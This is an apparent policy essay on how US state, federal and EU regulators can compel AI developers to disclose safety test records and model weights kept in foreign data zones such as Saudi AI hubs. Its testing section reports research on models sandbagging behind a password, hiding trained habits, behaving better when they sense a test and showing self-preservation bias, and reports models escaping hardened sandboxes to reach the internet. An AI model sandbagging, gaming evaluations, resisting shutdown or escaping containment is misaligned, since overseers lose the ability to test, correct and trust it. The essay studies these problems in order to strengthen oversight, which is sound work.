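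The strongest precedent for a company that wants to resist is a sealed case from 1987, in which the appeals court in Washington cancelled a contempt order against a bank owned by a foreign state. The order would have made the bank break that state's law within the state's own borders, and the judges thought Americans would be affronted if a foreign court did the same to them. But they stressed that nobody had accused the bank of wrongdoing. The FTC is investigating Anthropic's and OpenAI's own conduct, so neither could claim to be a bystander. In 2019 the same court also upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had relied on the 1987 ruling.

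### The company that belonged to "Country A"

The closest ruling to a case involving a state-owned AI company in a data zone comes from Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. In 2018 a grand jury working with Mueller sent a subpoena to a company wholly owned by a foreign state. The courts kept the identities of the company and the state secret, calling them "the Corporation" and "Country A". The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the company was the National Bank of Egypt.

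The company refused to produce the records. Beryl Howell, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, held it in contempt and fined it $50,000 a day, which comes to $3.5 million over ten weeks. She suspended the fine during the company's appeal. The appeals court upheld her decision in December 2018 and published its full reasons on 8 January 2019. The same day, the Supreme Court declined to delay the fine any further, and the daily charges began a week later. In March the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. The company eventually handed over records.

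The company's main defence was immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. It argued that the Act protects foreign states from criminal proceedings, and that the exceptions, including the one for commercial activity, apply only to civil ones. On that reading, a state-owned company could never be made to answer a grand jury, which the appeals court found implausible. The judges reasoned that even if the Act gave immunity in criminal matters, its exceptions would apply there too. They found a reasonable probability that the records concerned commercial activity abroad with a direct effect in the United States, relying partly on evidence the company was not allowed to see.

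The company also argued that a court could not fine a foreign state. The Act restricts the seizure of a foreign state's property, which limits how a court can collect a fine, but the judges found nothing in it that stops a court from imposing one. An appeals court in New Orleans had decided otherwise in 2006 in a case against the Republic of Congo, so the question is not settled nationally.

The company's last defence was that Country A's law forbade disclosure. The company had to prove this and did not convince the judges, who read the statute themselves and found that it did not support the broad reading offered by the company's lawyers and a regulator in Country A. As in Nuctech's case, the defence failed before anyone had to weigh one country's interests against another's. A state that wanted to protect its AI company would therefore need a statute, passed before the dispute began, that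 plainly covered the records.

Part of this reasoning is now out of date. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case against Turkey's Halkbank, that the 1976 Act does not apply to criminal cases. A state-owned company that received a grand jury subpoena today would therefore have to rely on older, judge-made rules of immunity. The Act still applies to civil cases, including those the FTC brings. Suppose Saudi Arabia's Humain sold a chatbot in the United States, kept its safety tests in a Riyadh data zone and ignored an FTC demand. The FTC would have an easier argument than Mueller did, because the commercial activity would take place in the United States. Collecting a fine would depend on whether Humain had property there, such as a bank account or money that American customers owed it.

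### What California and New York can ask for

A subpoena helps only an agency that already suspects something, but two state laws require AI companies to report without being asked. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

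Both laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another agreed or stated schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, over which the EU's powers are disputed.

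| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
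| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with owners and contacts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), and the registration rules and penalties come from its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The definition of an incident is narrow. If thieves copied a model's weights from a data centre in the Gulf, for example, the developer would have to report the theft itself only if it led to death or injury.

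California lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. New York's rule is nearly identical (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). Neither law expressly lets officials demand the full version, so they would have to use the states' general investigative powers, which let attorneys general issue subpoenas. Several states sent OpenAI a subpoena in June over the safety of its users (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). The five-year rule ensures that the full version still exists when a subpoena arrives, but the AI Act's articles on models have no such safeguard for most records.

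California also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A developer may not use a contract to stop them. An engineer in San Francisco who has read a report stored in Riyadh can therefore describe it to the attorney general, even if the hosting agreement requires confidentiality.

Enforcement is only beginning. New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California has passed two more laws on outside auditors, but the deadline for the auditors' register is 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

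### Weights and location under the state laws

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials access to a model's weights or lets them test it. Both require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Those descriptions might reveal that the weights are in a foreign data zone, but a developer could redact the location as a security detail. New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it could probably require developers to say where they store their weights. But a rule requiring them to hand over the weights would be hard to describe as a reporting requirement.

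The FTC has a better claim, because a weights file under a company's control is electronic data much like any other. The agency would still have to explain why it needed the file to investigate deception, and the company would object to the security risk. The documents Curi listed do not include weights.

Neither state law makes a developer's duties depend on where it keeps its records. The RAISE Act does, however, apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That includes a model that runs on servers in Riyadh and answers users in Brooklyn, but not one that a company develops and uses only in Riyadh, so New York would receive no summary of the latter's risks. SB 53 has no such limit, and a San Francisco company would have to report to California on its internal models wherever they ran.

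The two states also differ in whom they can share incident reports with. California can share them with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government. New York can share them with "other governmental entities", which need not be American. On its face, that would allow New York to forward a report to the EU's AI Office, which could then ask the developer about an incident it might not otherwise have learned of.

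## Testing a model whose weights stay in the data centre

California and New York will learn about AI models mainly from what developers write about them, while the EU's AI Office can demand access to the models themselves. If a model stays in a data centre in Riyadh, testers in Brussels can learn a good deal about how it behaves, but very little about what else the data centre holds.

Distance is not the obstacle. A 10-gigabit link would carry a trillion-weight model's terabyte in minutes:

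8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Questions and answers travel even faster, since light in an optical fibre covers the 4,600 kilometres between the two cities in about 23 milliseconds. What testers can learn depends on how much of the model the company lets them access.

### Asking the model questions

The simplest way to test a model is to send it questions and read the answers, as customers do. Researchers call this black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get only this kind of access, and that they get it for days when they need weeks. The EU's code of practice for these models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.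 Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because its experiments would have taken too long to develop, according to the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

A company can make black-box tests much more informative without exposing the weights. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections during testing and let AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that exploited them and worked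 about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The way a tester prompts the model also matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each model's habit. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when a second AI wrote batches of unfinished text for the model to continue. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the model has to accept raw text outside the usual chat format. A public interface may not allow that, so the AI Office would have to ask for it specifically.

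### Internal signals and fine-tuning

The next level of access covers activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) and fine-tuning (training the model a little further). Both can help expose a model that deliberately does badly in tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. METR, an American nonprofit that tests models, admitted that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk quoted this to the European Commission as a reason to demand more access than an interface provides.

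*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) showed how hard sandbagging is to catch. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the question contained a password. A second team had to identify them. It spent 160 hours reading answers, trying different prompts and running lie detectors on the activations, but classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

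However, training on a single worked example of a test question restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Some honest models also improved, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. A regulator that mainly wants to know what a model can do could accept that, but sandbagging that a model develops on its own may be harder to undo than sandbagging controlled by a password.

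Fine-tuning also shows what a model would do for someone who stole it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) proposed altering a model's weights or activations as a standard part of testing. *TamperBench* (2026) described cheap ways to remove safeguards and bring out dangerous abilities.

Activations can reveal whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that Anthropic found almost no unsafe answers from a Claude 4.5 model in standard tests, but the rate reached 8% in one trial when researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without this kind of access to a model's internals, outside testers may soon struggle to verify safety claims rigorously.

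Other results are less alarming. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing the signal in a version of Llama 3.3 barely changed the model's measured bias towards preserving itself. Strengthening the signal cut the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, so a model that noticed the test would have looked safer than it was. The researchers could not run this check on Claude Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic does not release its weights. In *AuditBench*, tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and helped little or not at all on the others. An AI agent was using the tools, and a skilled person might get more out of them.

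Testers can do all of this remotely. The company can build an interface that returns activations or runs a tester's fine-tuning job while the weights stay on its servers. A model with 100 layers of 10,000 two-byte values produces about two megabytes of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), so it makes sense to run the analysis in the data centre and send back only the results.

The AI Office should name the specific kinds of access it wants instead of asking for "grey-box access", because researchers define that term differently. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean fine-tuning and a partial view of the activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs and the operator's instructions to the model, with no view of the model's internals.

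### The weights and the hosting system

Holding the weights mainly makes testers more independent of the company. They can run the model on their own machines, repeat a test a year later and work without the company watching. A good interface would let them make most of the same measurements without the weights.

An inspector with access to the hosting system can read its logs, which record what users asked and what an AI agent did, including each outside tool it used. After an incident, these logs are usually more useful than the weights, because testing the weights shows only what the model might do. The system may also record what else is running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including jobs that are part of training. An inspector who could read such a list would learn about models the company had never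 mentioned, if the list was complete.

### Why companies keep weights to themselves

Theft is the most serious objection. Nobody can get back a stolen copy, and each extra place that holds the file is another place to steal it from. Even partial access can reveal something about a model. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An expert who tests several companies' models may also unintentionally pass trade secrets between them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, nevertheless recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns should not impede tests critical to safety.

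Export rules could stop a transfer that the company was willing to make. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for some allies. In May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. If the US adopted a similar rule, a developer might need a licence to send weights to Riyadh, and perhaps another to send them on to Brussels.

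A developer's home government can also interfere without a formal rule and for reasons unrelated to where the servers are. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. The White House had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

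Isolation from the internet is a newer obstacle. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026), one of OpenAI's models used a misconfiguration to get online on 20 September, and in October the company said it would train its most advanced models without internet access. Containment is the first layer of protection in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. Headings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* indicate that when the company set its own models to attack the new barriers, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. A connection for outside testers could be another such route, so a company would have a legitimate reason to refuse one.

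However, the isolation applies to models in development, and customers still reach released models over the internet. A regulator can test a released model over a similar connection, but testers might have to go to the data centre to test an unreleased one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that full separation would require research teams to "essentially be embedded inside of data centers".

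Testers have also had to tighten their own security. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents with internet access acted against real people, and resumed most of its work only after adding stricter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Is it the same model?

The company could connect testers to a more cautious version than the one it sells. It could also change the model after the test for ordinary reasons. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release.

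**Comparing answers.** The AI Office could open an ordinary customer account, send the same questions to the public service and to the test connection, and compare the results statistically. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the weights Meta had published. The method works from anywhere and needs no cooperation from the host. It cannot show why answers differ, and the cause may be harmless, such as a change made to save memory. It would also miss a behaviour that appears only after someone enters a secret password.

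**Fingerprinting the weights.** A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a whole file. Changing one weight changes the code completely, and the code reveals nothing useful about the weights. At two gigabytes a second, fingerprinting a terabyte takes a little over eight minutes. A developer could give the AI Office the fingerprint of each version it releases, including any compressed copies it runs to save money. The mathematics is old and reliable, but the company does the calculation, so it could fingerprint one file while running another.

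Some chips support hardware attestation, which lets them sign a report of the software running on a machine, using a secret key from the manufacturer. If that software computes a fingerprint of the weights before loading them, the report ties the model's answers to a particular file. Nvidia sells AI chips with attestation, and since 2024 Apple's devices have used a similar check before sending data to the company's AI servers. The technique therefore already works in commercial products, mainly to reassure customers.

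Attestation is less convincing when the company under investigation owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 placed between a computer's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and an operator with such a key can forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access, which the data centre's operator has. Someone would therefore have to inspect the machines, or at least seal them, before a regulator could rely on attestation against a determined company.

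**Mathematical proof.** A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from weights with a given fingerprint, without revealing the weights or trusting the hardware. In 2024 a method called zkLLM produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times larger, and a full evaluation involves thousands of answers. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such tools probably had to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale.

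Apollo Research has suggested letting testers examine weights in a room built for handling secrets, so that they cannot take a copy away. There, an evaluator could watch the company read the file from storage, calculate its fingerprint on a machine she had brought, and load the same file for testing. She could record the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, then put the same questions to the public service from Brussels. This would give stronger evidence than any remote method that the stored file, the tested model and the public service share the same weights.

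EU officials would need Saudi consent to work in Riyadh, but the company could send a copy of the weights to a secure site in Dublin in 13 minutes and hold the testing session there. A developer with many European customers may already run the model in a European data centre. The AI Office needs to visit the data zone only if it wants to know about the zone itself.

### What testers cannot see from outside

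| Question | Can testers answer it from Brussels? |
|---|---|
| Will the model on sale help with a dangerous task? | Yes, through an interface |
| What could it do without its safeguards? | Mostly, if the company provides such a version or allows fine-tuning |
| Does it behave differently when it suspects a test? | Partly, if the company provides access to activations |
| Is the tested model the one on sale? | Usually, by comparing answers |
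| Is the file in the data zone the one they tested? | Not reliably, unless somebody has checked the machines |
| What did the model do during an incident? | Only as far as the company's logs are complete |
| Does the zone hold an undisclosed copy or training run? | No |

It is nearly impossible to rule out an undisclosed copy of a model. A terabyte of data fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, and a stored file uses no computing power. Even an inspector with full access to the building could miss the copy, because an encrypted model looks like any other encrypted data.

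A large training run is harder to hide. Both California's and New York's laws start at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If a chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of that size takes:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

That would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 42 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellite pictures, chip sales and electricity contracts can show that a site has this capacity, but not whether the chips are training a secret model or answering customers' questions. In a data zone with many tenants, almost any level of use has an innocent explanation.

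Smaller runs leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a hidden habit into a model with as few as 6,000 example conversations, a job that would go unnoticed among a busy data centre's other work. An inspector looking for such a run would need the records of jobs on the machines and a way to check that nobody had edited them. The AI Office can write to the developer from Brussels to ask whether other copies or training runs exist. A false answer carries the same maximum fine as a refusal, and the engineers who ran the job would know that the answer was false.

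## One request put to four kinds of data zone

This example is invented, because Saudi Arabia does not appear to have opened any of its planned hubs. It is February 2027, and Saudi Arabia has enacted the draft Global AI Hub Law unchanged. The AI Office suspects that one of the most capable language models on sale in Europe is better at breaking into computer networks than its documentation states. The Office uses Article 91 of the AI Act to ask the developer for full transcripts of the model's hacking tests, and adopts a decision under Article 92 demanding access to the weights. The transcripts and weights are stored only in a hub in Riyadh, but the developer's engineers can open them from their desks.

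When the developer is a company, it takes in €4 billion a year, a tenth of it from the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of the total, or €120 million. The table shows what would happen to the request in each kind of data zone.

| Who stores the model, and where | Who receives the request? | Does a law forbid compliance? | Is Saudi help needed? | What can the AI Office do after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
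| American company, Virtual Hub designating the United States | The company or its EU representative | Not for the company's own tests | No | Fine the company and restrict sales |
| American company, Extended Hub under an American–Saudi agreement | The company or its EU representative | Only if the agreement or American law adds a ban | No | Fine the company and restrict sales |
| Foreign government, Private Hub | The ministry that offers the model, or its EU representative | Perhaps the government's own secrecy law | No, and Saudi officials could not search the hub anyway | Restrict sales, or impose a fine that may be hard to collect |
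| French company, Virtual Hub designating France | The company in France | No | No, but French orders would get it | Fine the company, with French authorities to collect, and restrict sales |

### The American company

In the Virtual Hub, the company rents space from a Saudi cloud provider. It answers the AI Office by having an engineer copy the transcripts and open a connection to the weights. Network problems would be a weak excuse for not delivering the transcripts, because the European Commission's implementing regulation allows registered mail or hand delivery when sending documents digitally is impossible or exceedingly difficult. A courier could carry the transcripts to Brussels on a drive.

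American privacy law could be an obstacle if the transcripts contained customers' messages, but staff wrote the test questions in them. The choice of the United States as the designated state matters only if the company refuses and the AI Office turns to the cloud provider, which would have to obey American orders but not European ones.

In an Extended Hub, the company would run the site itself and might have the same immunities as in a Private Hub. Those immunities would bind Saudi courts, so they would make little difference to a fine imposed by the Commission and reviewed by EU judges. The hub type would matter more for a visit. Evaluators who wanted to watch the company load the weights in Riyadh would need Saudi consent and probably American consent.

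The United States may never sign such an agreement. Daly and Cooper (2026) reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that on 20 November 2026 President Trump said American companies building AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He gave no details about enforcement and had not yet told his officials. A tax on building might apply to an Extended Hub operator but not to a company that only rents servers in a Virtual Hub.

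According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg suggested in 2025 that hubs could also serve American interests by giving the United States control over computing power in Saudi Arabia and keeping advanced military AI from China. A government that signed a hub agreement for those reasons would negotiate hard over who could use the chips, and would probably give little thought to what EU regulators could read.

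### The foreign government

According to CMS's comparison of the three hubs, a Private Hub is for the guest state's "sole use". A ministry that used one to serve paying customers in Europe would probably be breaking the hub's rules. It would more likely run the European service from another data centre. The AI Office could arrange to test the model there without involving the hub, but the transcripts would still be in Riyadh.

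The ministry's EU representative can receive the request, so the Commission need not serve papers on a foreign government. Saudi officials may enter a Private Hub only in an emergency, but the guest state could invite the evaluators in if its agreement with Saudi Arabia followed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*. The government under investigation would therefore decide whether the evaluators could enter.

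A ministry has no turnover in the usual sense, so the maximum fine might be only €15 million, and even that could be difficult to collect. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A quick primer on state immunity for financial institutions* (2017) warns lenders that immunity can leave them without a remedy against a state that defaults. The Commission would have a better chance of collecting money that European customers owed for using the model, because that money comes from trade.

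A regulator can restrict sales without seizing anything. If the ministry ignored the restriction, its representative would have to resign, and the ministry could not lawfully offer the model in the EU until it appointed a new representative.

### The French company

The AI Office can write to the French company's head office. The French blocking statute of 1968 is aimed at foreign authorities, and an EU regulation would override it even if it applied. If the company refused, a French court could order it to produce the transcripts, assuming French law gave the court that power. Saudi authorities would help enforce the order once it was final, even if they doubted the Commission's own standing.

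The French company has therefore chosen the hub that protects it least from EU regulators. It would need another reason to want that hub, such as cheap electricity or customers in the Gulf.

Both companies in Virtual Hubs also have a reason to settle quickly and quietly. If the Commission announced that it suspected a model of being unusually good at hacking, Saudi officials might use their reserved power over harmful content to inspect the model themselves.

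### Changing one fact at a time

**No assets in the Union.** Suppose the American company has no office, property or bank account in the EU. The Commission can fine it €120 million but may have nothing to seize, so the main threat is the loss of European customers. Those customers spend €400 million a year. If a quarter of that is profit, leaving the EU market would cost the company €100 million a year. Paying the fine would be better than leaving, and sending the transcripts would be better still unless they are very damaging.

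A company that made only 1% of its sales in Europe would earn €10 million a year there on the same assumptions. The fine would equal 12 years of European profit, and the company might well leave. If it opened an office in Dublin ten years later, though, it might still owe the money. The European Commission has five years to enforce a final fine, but each attempt to collect restarts that period, with no overall limit.

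If the United States forbade its companies to give safety tests or model weights to foreign authorities without a licence, the ban would be a more serious obstacle than anything in the Saudi draft, because the engineers who would send the files live in California. It would have the same effect if the servers were in Texas.

Under the reasoning in the Nuctech case, the company would have to apply for a licence before it could rely on the ban. If American officials refused it, the Commission might reduce the fine but could still restrict sales. The hub would add little to the ban. O'Connell does not mention orders to withhold content among those that Saudi authorities would help enforce, so Saudi Arabia might have no duty to help enforce the American ban.

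A foreign government that banned its own ministry from answering the request would have a weaker excuse, because it could lift the ban. France could not validly forbid its company to comply, because EU law takes precedence over French law.

**A model never sold in Europe.** The AI Act's rules for these models apply only once a provider places a model on the EU market. If their models were not on that market, all four recipients could refuse the request, wherever they kept the servers. A developer that sold only a chatbot built on its own model would still be covered, because the Act's recitals treat the model as on the market when the product is.

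A harder case is a company that keeps its strongest model in Riyadh for internal use and trains a smaller model on the stronger one's answers. If the company sells the smaller model in Europe, the AI Office could ask about the stronger one to the extent needed to assess the smaller one. A demand for the stronger model's weights would be much easier to challenge.

**Weights held by the cloud host.** Suppose the developer has deleted its own copies of the weights and only the Saudi cloud host still has them. The AI Office cannot use Articles 91 and 92 against the host, because the host did not develop the model and does not sell it under its own name. The developer still has to provide access.

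Control of data held abroad depends largely on who holds the encryption keys. Google Cloud, which sells services for this purpose, says a state can keep control of its data abroad by controlling the keys. A company can do the same. If the developer has the only keys, the host cannot read the weights, and the developer can hardly deny that it controls them.

The host would have real power over access if it held the keys and could refuse to return the file. It would be odd for a developer to agree to those terms. The Saudi draft's 120-day period for moving content out of a closed Virtual Hub also implies that customers can retrieve what they store. A developer that had given up the ability to retrieve its file would struggle to persuade the Commission that it was blameless.

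### Refusing a request and hiding a record

The results mostly support the view that control over the company makes the data zone nearly irrelevant. A developer needs its test results to improve the model and needs to run the weights to earn money from them. If it locked itself out to keep regulators out, it could do neither. So the developer will normally keep someone on staff who can open the files, and an order to the company is enough to obtain them.

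The opposing view is that a regulator without a right of entry or the host state's help must trust what it is shown. Its strongest argument is that surprise inspections deter lying. A company that hides a document from competition inspectors in Brussels has to worry that they will arrive unannounced and find it, but EU inspectors cannot do that in Riyadh.

Suppose one transcript shows the model breaking into a simulated hospital network. If the developer openly refuses to hand it over, it risks a fine of €120 million. It could instead send everything else and deny that the transcript exists. The maximum fine for a false answer is the same, but the Commission can impose it only if it discovers the lie. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, and the Commission would impose the maximum fine either way, the expected cost of lying is:

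0.1 × €120 million = €12 million.

Refusing openly would cost ten times as much as lying. It would also alert the AI Office that something was missing, whereas a successful lie might lead the Office to close the case.

The first view is therefore right about refusals and the second about concealment, which is the more serious safety problem. But the data zone causes only part of that problem. EU officials could not search a data centre in Texas either, although American authorities could. If the company moved its files to a Virtual Hub that designated the United States, American authorities could still order the cloud provider to produce them. Moving them to a Private Hub would matter more, because the guest state would control any search and might itself be hiding the file.

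A developer that lies also has to keep the lie hidden for a long time. Engineers change jobs, and a dangerous model may cause an incident that contradicts its test record. The European Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the conduct is continuing, the five-year limit on imposing fines starts only when it ends, although a developer would surely argue that sending a single false letter is not continuing conduct and that the five years started the day it sent the letter.

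### Copies kept in the Union

The simplest remedy is to require developers to keep copies of their test records in the EU. A non-EU developer's representative must already keep the technical documentation, and the EU could extend that duty to test transcripts. A million test conversations of 20 kilobytes each would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Since the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres that Nighat describes, developers have had their own reasons to store a copy elsewhere.

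Transcripts of successful hacking attempts are sensitive, and a small firm that represents developers might not store them safely. The developer could instead deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each transcript on the day of the test, which would expose any later edits. But nobody can recover a lost transcript from its fingerprint, and a test that the developer never logged would leave nothing to compare.

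The AI Office could make some progress without new legislation. It can make a developer's commitments on systemic risk binding, and these could include keeping transcripts in the Union. The implementing regulation also provides for companies to share information through an API in real time or close to it, and lets the European Commission set the method and duration. A developer could use such a connection to send incident logs from Riyadh as its systems created them, which would leave it little time to edit them.

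Because model weights could be stolen, a developer would do better to bring them to Europe only temporarily, for a testing session at a secure site.

### Inspection clauses in hub agreements

Governments could agree on when a foreign regulator may enter a hub. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its territory through creative use of international law and technology. If states can agree on new protections for data abroad, they can also include exceptions for inspectors.

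The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published the most developed proposal in May 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, the proposal calls for a log of disclosure requests that independent overseers, such as a joint commission, could review. It also recommends independent audits of the hub, and AI safety evaluations that become more demanding as the work becomes more sensitive.

These measures are meant to build trust between the host state and the guest state, so they would not by themselves give the AI Office any rights. The two governments would have to name it as a recipient of the audit reports or let it nominate an auditor. An auditor could check the machines and the records of jobs running on them, which would address concealment more directly than a copy in Dublin would. But the proposal also favours strong encryption without keys for intermediaries, so the joint commission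 might see that someone had asked for a file but be unable to read it.

France might well agree to name the AI Office, but it could already help by issuing its own orders. The United States has less reason to give EU officials a right to inspect an American company in Riyadh, and a government hiding its own model has even less. The AI Office is therefore most likely to get these clauses from governments that could help it without them.

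For Virtual Hubs, which need no agreement between governments, Saudi Arabia could instead make audits a condition of approval. According to O'Connell, the new Competent Authority is supposed to monitor lawful conduct and compliance with international security and privacy standards across the hubs, so this would not add much to its job. But it would make the hubs less attractive to customers who want little oversight.

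### Waivers of immunity

The EU could require any government that sells an AI model in Europe to waive its immunity first. Banks commonly ask for similar waivers when they lend to foreign states. The AI Act contains no such condition, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to add one.

A state that agrees to let a court hear a case has not automatically agreed to let anyone seize its property, so the waiver would have to cover both. It should also name the assets concerned, such as the accounts that receive payments from European customers. The EU would gain little from a waiver over the servers in Riyadh, because EU officials still could not go there to seize them and Saudi police would have no duty to do it for them.

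A waiver of state immunity would help only with the foreign government's model, because private companies have no such immunity to waive. It would make the threat of a fine against that government more credible. Some governments would refuse to sign and keep their models out of Europe, which may be acceptable to a regulator but less acceptable to customers.

### Help from other regulators

The AI Office could also ask a regulator in the designated state to order disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission can already gather evidence for foreign agencies in deception cases, but a broader arrangement would also have to cover missing safety records.

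Competition law offers two models. Under a 1991 agreement, EU and American authorities can ask each other to act against anticompetitive conduct on the other's territory, but they generally need a company's consent to exchange its confidential documents. The EU's agreement with Switzerland, in force since 2014, lets the two sides exchange some confidential evidence without consent, but only evidence they already have. An AI agreement would need to let one regulator collect new evidence for the other and provide a way to preserve files quickly while the company appealed.

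Such an agreement would help most against concealment if the American regulator could also search the company's offices or question its engineers under oath. It would depend on American goodwill, and the White House's short-lived request to review new models before British testers saw them suggests that this goodwill is unreliable.
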